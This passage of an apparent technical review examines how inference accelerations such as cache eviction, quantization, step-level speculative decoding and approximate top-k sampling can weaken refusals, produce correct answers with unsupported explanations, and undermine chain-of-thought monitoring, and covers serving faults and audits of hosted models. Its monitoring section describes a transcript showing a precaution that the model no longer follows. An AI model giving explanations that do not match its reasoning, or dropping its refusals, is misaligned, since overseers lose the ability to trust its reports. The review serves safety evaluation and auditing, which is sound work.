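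Papers on newer methods report much smaller losses. *ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) combines eviction with quantization according to the importance of each passage of thinking, and reports near-lossless accuracy with less than 5% of the cache. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) makes a similar claim for attention that learns which blocks to read, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens on AIME. That budget is at least eight times as large as those in the *Hold Onto That Thought* tests, so the results do not conflict.

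### Correct answers with faulty explanations

Accuracy does not measure whether the model can still justify its answer. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) had Qwen3-8B write its thinking with a full cache, then compressed the cache for that thinking before the model wrote its final response. Every method therefore started from the same thinking, and eviction methods kept 256 tokens of it. A language model judged whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning supported it. Its judgments of the reasoning matched a person's on 94.6% of 400 responses.

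The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of correct answers that came with faulty reasoning, both in percent.

| Test | Full cache | SnapKV | KIVI, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 67.4 / 4.3 | 50.0 / 65.5 | 67.4 / 4.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.7 / 42.3 | 56.7 / 76.9 | 58.8 / 55.5 |
| Medical calculations | 43.8 / 6.2 | 40.0 / 13.3 | 44.0 / 8.6 |
| Finding facts in long texts | 78.9 / 13.4 | 59.5 / 29.0 | 64.3 / 17.6 |

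On the science test, SnapKV lowered accuracy by only one point, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose from 42% to 77%. SnapKV kept enough of the model's thinking to recover the answer, but not the steps that led to it. On AIME, the model stated the answer and built an unsupported derivation around it in 94% of faulty cases with SnapKV, compared with 58% with the full cache, which produced far fewer faulty cases.

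Ai and colleagues conclude that quantization largely avoids the problem because it keeps every token. That conclusion holds for AIME, but the quantization method KIVI lost 14.6 points on the long texts, and its share of faulty reasoning on the science test rose by 13 points.

The effect may also be much weaker in ordinary use, where the cache is compressed while the model is still thinking. In a test of this setting on the 30 AIME problems from 2026, SnapKV reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 26.7%, and none of the eight correct answers had faulty reasoning. If 65.5% of correct answers truly had faulty reasoning, the chance of finding none in eight would be about 1 in 5,000. The paper states that the pattern persists here, but the results mostly show a loss of accuracy, which an operator would notice.

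### Accepting whole steps from a smaller model

Some speculative schemes for reasoning models check whole steps instead of tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes one of them, SpecReason, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025. A small model drafts the next step, and the large model rates its quality from 1 to 10. If the rating is high enough, the step stays. Otherwise the large model writes its own. *Vanguard* (2026) points out that in schemes of this type the large model reads every draft but writes only the replacements for steps it rejects, so the accepted steps are the small model's text.

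SpecReason is an approximate method because a step can deserve a high rating even if the large model would almost never have written it. *SSR* (2025) reports that SpecReason speeds up inference by 1.5 to 2.5 times and improves accuracy by up to 9.9%. An exact method would leave expected accuracy unchanged, so a real gain of this size would indicate that the output distribution had changed.

*ConfSpec* (2026), which uses the models' confidence to decide whether to accept a step, describes its output as matching the target model's distribution "up to verification errors". That qualification is too narrow, because even a judge that never accepted a mistaken step would accept correct steps that the target model would rarely choose. By contrast, *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes a lossless scheme that uses sparse attention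 only to produce drafts. It reports 1.36 times the throughput of existing systems.

The risk that step-level acceptance poses to refusals is an inference from how the method works. If the draft model in the refuse/comply example wrote the first step of thinking, and the judge accepted any coherent step, half the replies could comply instead of 8%. A judge that also checked whether the step was safe might prevent this. SpecReason's speed and accuracy figures don't indicate which would happen.

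### Refusals in accelerated reasoning models

Direct evidence on refusals is scarce. Yuan, Ai and their colleagues, like both Liu teams, measured problem-solving, and a drop in mathematics scores is not evidence that models refuse less often. The main studies of refusals with compressed caches don't fill this gap, because *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers instruction-tuned models, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested eviction on small chat models.

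The closest measurement concerns quantized weights. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters to be safer and to think for a requested number of tokens. They then tested the models on 60 jailbreak prompts, using greedy decoding and classifying the replies with Llama Guard. With 512 tokens of thinking, 4-bit weights cut the share of safe replies from 40% to 10% (24 prompts to 6). With 8-bit weights, the share fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, a difference of two to four prompts that could be noise.

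The 4-bit weights caused a large measured loss of safety, but they also caused a significant drop on all three skill tests, so the damage was general. Training had also used Llama Guard to reward safe replies, so the models may have learned to satisfy this particular judge. Neither result shows how a compressed cache would behave.

Longer thinking made the models safer at every precision. Eviction also lengthens the reasoning, but much of the added length is repetition, so it is not evidence that eviction improves safety.

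Eviction may do less harm to refusals than to mathematics because of when it happens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports that models often settle whether to refuse as the thinking begins. If a program drops entries only once the cache is full, a short harmful request will still be intact when the thinking begins. Quantization, by contrast, affects the cache from the first token. This prediction would fail for a long prompt that the program compresses before the thinking starts.

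### Monitoring the written reasoning

Developers also read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour that the final answer would not reveal. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to detect the behaviour in question. In one of their experiments, probes of the models' internals found signs of a security flaw, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common label. In another, a monitor could tell which answers a misleading hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals did not isolate a compact mechanism.

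Ai and colleagues kept the thinking fixed and examined what the model wrote afterwards, so a monitor that read only the thinking would have seen the same text under every method. Although they found faulty explanations, they therefore did not test monitoring.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained to reason more briefly. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Researchers could measure the effect of cache compression directly by running the same test with a full cache and a compressed one, but the studies of accelerated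 reasoning described here did not.

Exact speculative decoding should not affect a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because it doesn't change the distribution of the reasoning text. With step-level acceptance, the monitor would be reading a mixture of two models' writing. The text might still reveal a harmful plan, but it would be weaker evidence about how the large model reasons by itself.

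Eviction may also cause a problem because the transcript keeps every step, including those the program has removed from the cache. A model might write early on that a request is dangerous and that it should leave out certain details, then include those details after the program evicts that passage. A monitor that reads the whole transcript would see a sensible precaution, but the model could no longer attend to it.

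## Approximate sampling and faults in deployed services

Approximate sampling leaves the model's logits unchanged and affects only how the program picks a token from them. When the search for likely tokens works correctly, it mostly misses tokens that the model was unlikely to produce. But in August 2025, a faulty search sometimes dropped the most probable token, as Anthropic explained the following month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company's usual tests had not caught the fault.

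### From logits to a token

After applying the temperature and converting the logits to probabilities, many services discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. The service then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and uses them to draw a token at random.

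These settings can change a model's safety behaviour even when the program applies them exactly. In the refuse/comply example, the target model refuses 90% of the time, complies 8% and does something else 2%. If p is 0.95, the program keeps "refuse" and "comply", and the compliance rate rises only from 8% to 8.2%. If p is 0.85, only "refuse" remains and the model never complies. But on a prompt where the model complies 90% of the time and refuses 8%, a p of 0.85 would eliminate the refusals. Anthropic typically uses 0.99 or 0.999, which would keep all three tokens.

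### How a bucketed search misses a token

Finding the top k tokens exactly can be slow, because the processor's cores have to combine their results. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method used on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The program assigns the tokens in the vocabulary to buckets in turn and keeps only the most probable token in each bucket. It then sorts the tokens it kept and returns the top k. If two of the true top k tokens are in the same bucket, the program loses the less probable one.

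Suppose a vocabulary has eight tokens and the program wants the top three, using four buckets.

| Place in vocabulary | Token | Probability | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | Sure | 0.12 | 2 |
| 3 | Here | 0.05 | 3 |
| 4 | The | 0.03 | 4 |
| 5 | I | 0.30 | 1 |
| 6 | Well | 0.02 | 2 |
| 7 | As | 0.01 | 3 |
| 8 | To | 0.02 | 4 |

The true top three are "Sorry", "I" and "Sure". But "I" shares a bucket with "Sorry", so the approximate search misses it and returns "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here". If "Sorry" and "I" (as in "I can't") begin refusals, and "Sure" and "Here" begin compliant replies, the chance of compliance rises from 14% with the exact top three to 27% with the approximate ones.

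Samaga and colleagues reduce such losses by using fewer buckets and keeping more tokens from each. If the program uses two buckets, one for odd places and one for even, and keeps two tokens from each, it still sorts only four candidates but now finds the correct top three.

Designers choose the number of buckets to reach a target recall, the average share of the true top k that the search finds. For the original method, the required number is

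B ≥ 1 / (1 − r^(1/(k − 1))),

where r is the target recall. Finding 95% of the top 64 tokens takes about 1,230 buckets. The formula assumes that the top tokens are in random places, and it is stricter than necessary. It counts a token as lost whenever another top token shares its bucket, although the more probable of the two survives. Samaga and colleagues prove a bound that needs only half as many buckets.

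The search mostly drops lower-ranked tokens. It drops a token only if a more probable one is in the same bucket, so with 1,230 buckets the second-ranked token has a 0.08% chance of being dropped and the 64th a 5% chance. It always keeps the top token, so a correct implementation never changes greedy decoding.

However, real vocabularies are not shuffled for every request. If a program always assigns tokens to buckets in the same way, two tokens that share a bucket will collide whenever both rank highly. Such a pair could cause the same error on many prompts even though average recall is high. Recall also weights all tokens equally, so missing a token whose probability is 30% counts the same as missing one whose probability is 0.01%.

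Key, Ribar and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Top-k for Increased Parallelism*, tested bucketed searches on the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, with k set to 256. The searches kept good recall and ran two to four times as fast as PyTorch's exact search. Recall doesn't measure how the generated text changes. A direct test would compare refusals under approximate and exact sampling on the same harmful prompts. Larsen's repeated runs provide only indirect evidence, because they used ordinary sampling. A lost token would be most likely to matter on the prompts that Larsen found unstable, where refusing and complying both have a substantial probability.

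### Fast samplers that are exact

A bucketed search is exact if it keeps the top k tokens from every bucket, because a token in the overall top k must also be in the top k of its own bucket. Key and colleagues list several exact methods that merge results from separate buckets in broadly this way. They also found that the exact library RAFT was particularly fast at picking a few values from a very long list. They measured their speedup for Llama's vocabulary against PyTorch's slower search, because RAFT doesn't support the 16-bit format they used.

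Another exact method samples without ranking the tokens. For each token, the program divides the logit by the temperature, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and adds −ln(−ln u) to the scaled logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability, provided that the random numbers are independent and there is no rounding error. The program can also search for the highest total in blocks, since the token with the highest total overall must also have the highest total in its block.

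### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; repair began on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
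| A misconfiguration on TPU servers made wrong tokens highly probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | No share given |
| The approximate top-k search returned wrong tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) | No share given |

The routing fault affected users unevenly. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The second fault was easier to recognise because Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts.

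The top-k fault had begun with a rounding problem. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to fp32 to save time. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could identify different ones.

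A hypothetical example shows how a filter can remove a token this way. Suppose one step computes the highest probability in fp32 as 0.5017, and another keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high. If the second step reads the same token's probability in bf16, the value rounds to 0.5000, because bf16 has no value between 0.5000 and 0.5039. The filter then rejects the most probable token because its rounded probability is below the threshold.

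The engineers added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug in the approximate top-k search. This bug sometimes made the search return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on.

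This failure differs from the losses the approximation allows, because a correct bucketed search always keeps the top token and the faulty one could drop it. If it dropped "refuse" in the refuse/comply example, only "comply" and "other" would remain. The compliance rate would then rise from 8% to 80%, and at temperature zero the model would always comply.

Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved some other operations to fp32. Its engineers had found during the investigation that exact search was no longer much slower than approximate search. The company marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in its status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025).

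### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group of servers first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The evaluations were noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

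Models may recover from a wrong token less reliably when refusing a request than when writing code. A model can correct a wrong variable name later in a program, but the experiments on relaxed acceptance suggest that one wrong token at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance. Anthropic did not publish refusal rates from the affected servers, so there is no evidence on whether this happened with Claude.

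Averages also hide faults that affect a small share of traffic. If a fault lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points on 0.8% of harmful requests, the overall rate would fall by only 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, when the share was 16%, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points. A test run on a healthy server would show no change. Comparing results separately for each type of server would make such a fault much easier to find.

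### Later faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small problems but no single large one. The problem most like Anthropic's fault was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. A bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

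The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it removed from service. It also found that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. In compaction, the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Like cache eviction, this saves space by discarding text that the model may later need.

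In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a caching change with an effect even closer to eviction. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older thinking once, to make resuming faster. A bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

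The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed code reviews by people and software, and several kinds of automated test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The fault was in the application, and Anthropic found no problem in the program that runs the model, so a developer who tested only the model would have missed it.

These incidents involved very large services and combinations of settings that no one had planned to test. They are also hard to interpret as experiments, because users did not send the same prompts to faulty and healthy servers, and neither they nor outside researchers could see which configuration had handled a request. None of the three company accounts includes a refusal rate or a jailbreak success rate. The faults may have weakened refusals, but the published evidence is about coding quality, garbled text and user complaints.

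### Comparing a hosted model with the original

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can run the original weights as a control and compare the replies with those from a company that hosts the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs only the text of the replies.

The test measures how similar replies are to one another. The authors' preferred measure counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. From two samples of replies, the auditor calculates

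distance = (average similarity within the original's sample) + (average similarity within the host's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

This quantity estimates the maximum mean discrepancy. If both samples come from the same distribution, replies from different samples are as similar to each other as replies from the same sample, so the estimate is close to zero.

In the refuse/comply example, where each reply is one token, a relaxed acceptance rule changed the original model's probabilities from 90%, 8% and 2% to 78%, 18% and 4%. Two replies from the original model match with probability 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02², or 0.817. Two replies from the relaxed system match with probability 0.642, and a reply from one matches a reply from the other with probability 0.717. The distance is 0.817 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.717, or about 0.025.

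Two small samples from the same model would also be some distance apart by chance, so the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the original model and records the distance between them. If the host's distance from the original is larger than 99% of these, the test rejects, at the 1% level, the claim that the two distributions are equal. Gao and colleagues ran the test against the original in both fp32 and fp16, and rejected only if the host differed from both, so that a host would not fail just for using an ordinary number format.

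In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized or watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models. They used Wikipedia passages for all four models and added coding and chat prompts for the two smaller ones.

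| Provider | Versions flagged | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 | 4 |
| Groq | 2 | 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 | 4 |
| Replicate | 1 | 2 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 | 12 |
| Anyscale | 0 | 1 |

Eleven of the 31 versions differed detectably from the original, some by a large margin. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Together was one of only two providers to disclose an optimisation that could change the output. It used quantization, and none of its four versions differed detectably from the original.

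The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which might be quantized weights, a watermark or a wrongly applied temperature setting. The size of the difference was also an imperfect guide to its effect, accounting for about 39% of the variation in how far coding accuracy differed. None of the three prompt sets was designed to test refusals, but an auditor could adapt the method to measure a change in refusal rates by using harmful prompts and counting two replies as similar when a judge gives both the same label.

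### Why honest providers can fail an audit

Later work has focused on how services can differ even when no one has swapped or damaged the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied a market in which 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Providers can differ in context length, quantization and safety wrappers, the paper's term for extra safety measures around the model. A safety wrapper could block harmful replies even if the model had stopped refusing, so an audit of refusals would need to distinguish the wrapper's blocks from the model's own refusals.

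A provider's default settings can also make an unchanged model look like a different one. Miao (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that changing only the configuration could make an endpoint fail an audit. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. Its statistic is the sum of the squared differences between two sets of choice frequencies, the same calculation as in the one-token example above.

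In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for these legitimate differences. They score each reply by how unlikely it is under the claimed model, compared with the model's own typical replies. They then choose the temperature at which the scores average about zero, which removes shifts that affect all the replies together. Finally, they count the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above expectation. The endpoint fails if this count is higher than it should be for any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

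The researchers tested this on 26 hosted versions of two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They had classed these versions as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short check. No version failed more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When they mixed in another model's replies for 10% of requests, an audit of 200 requests detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% mixtures in the settings compared, because its threshold had to be high enough to accept all the legitimate configurations. A rival method described in *DiFR*, which ranks each hosted reply among about 100 generated locally, did no better.

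This tolerance makes the audit less useful for detecting accelerations. Mei and colleagues include 8-bit and 4-bit weights among the legitimate configurations, so a provider can pass without serving the model at full precision. Three Qwen versions with 4-bit floating-point weights failed at most 0.3% of audits. Some 4-bit Gemma versions failed far more often on long replies, up to 53%, but the worst also added a system prompt and ignored the requested temperature. To detect a small drop in refusals, an auditor would need to define acceptable configurations more narrowly and test with harmful prompts.

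### Checks by the model's developer

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, checks other providers' versions of its models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*, wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. The company's own service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. But the company also found widespread differences between its service and those of other providers.

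The Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks, none of which measures refusals. The first confirms that a provider enforces the sampling settings, and the others cover reading text in images, visual reasoning, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test produces long outputs, so it can reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

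A single score can be misleading. In November 2025, an earlier version of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed both Moonshot and another provider, Fireworks, with perfect scores for the format of their tool calls, but the model made 1,958 calls when served by Moonshot and only 1,703 when served by Fireworks. The verifier therefore also compares when the model calls a tool on each service. Similarly, a safety check would have to compare which requests a model refuses, as well as whether its refusals are properly worded.

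Some differences between deployed services come from the chat template rather than from acceleration. The template arranges the system prompt, messages and tool descriptions into the text that the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of trying to match Moonshot's tool-call results, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A template error could also change refusals, so a test of an acceleration has to use the same template with and without it.

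### Serving settings in published safety tests

Safety results are easier to apply to a public service if the developer describes how it ran the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, which reports the model's safety tests, explains that the tests for disallowed content took place in a conversational setting. OpenAI does not intend this coding model for general chat and does not think those tests reflect its real-world risk. This caveat about the type of task is useful, but to judge the effect of an acceleration, a reader would also need to know the number formats of the weights and cache, the attention kernel, any speculative acceptance rule and the sampling method, and whether the public service uses the same ones.

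A company may not want to publish every detail of its servers, and those details can change weekly. It could still run a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts on its reference system and on each type of production server, then publish the difference in refusal rates with a confidence interval. Anthropic has committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and Tibo describes evaluations on OpenAI's. If these evaluations also measured refusals, each company would have a controlled comparison on the servers people use.
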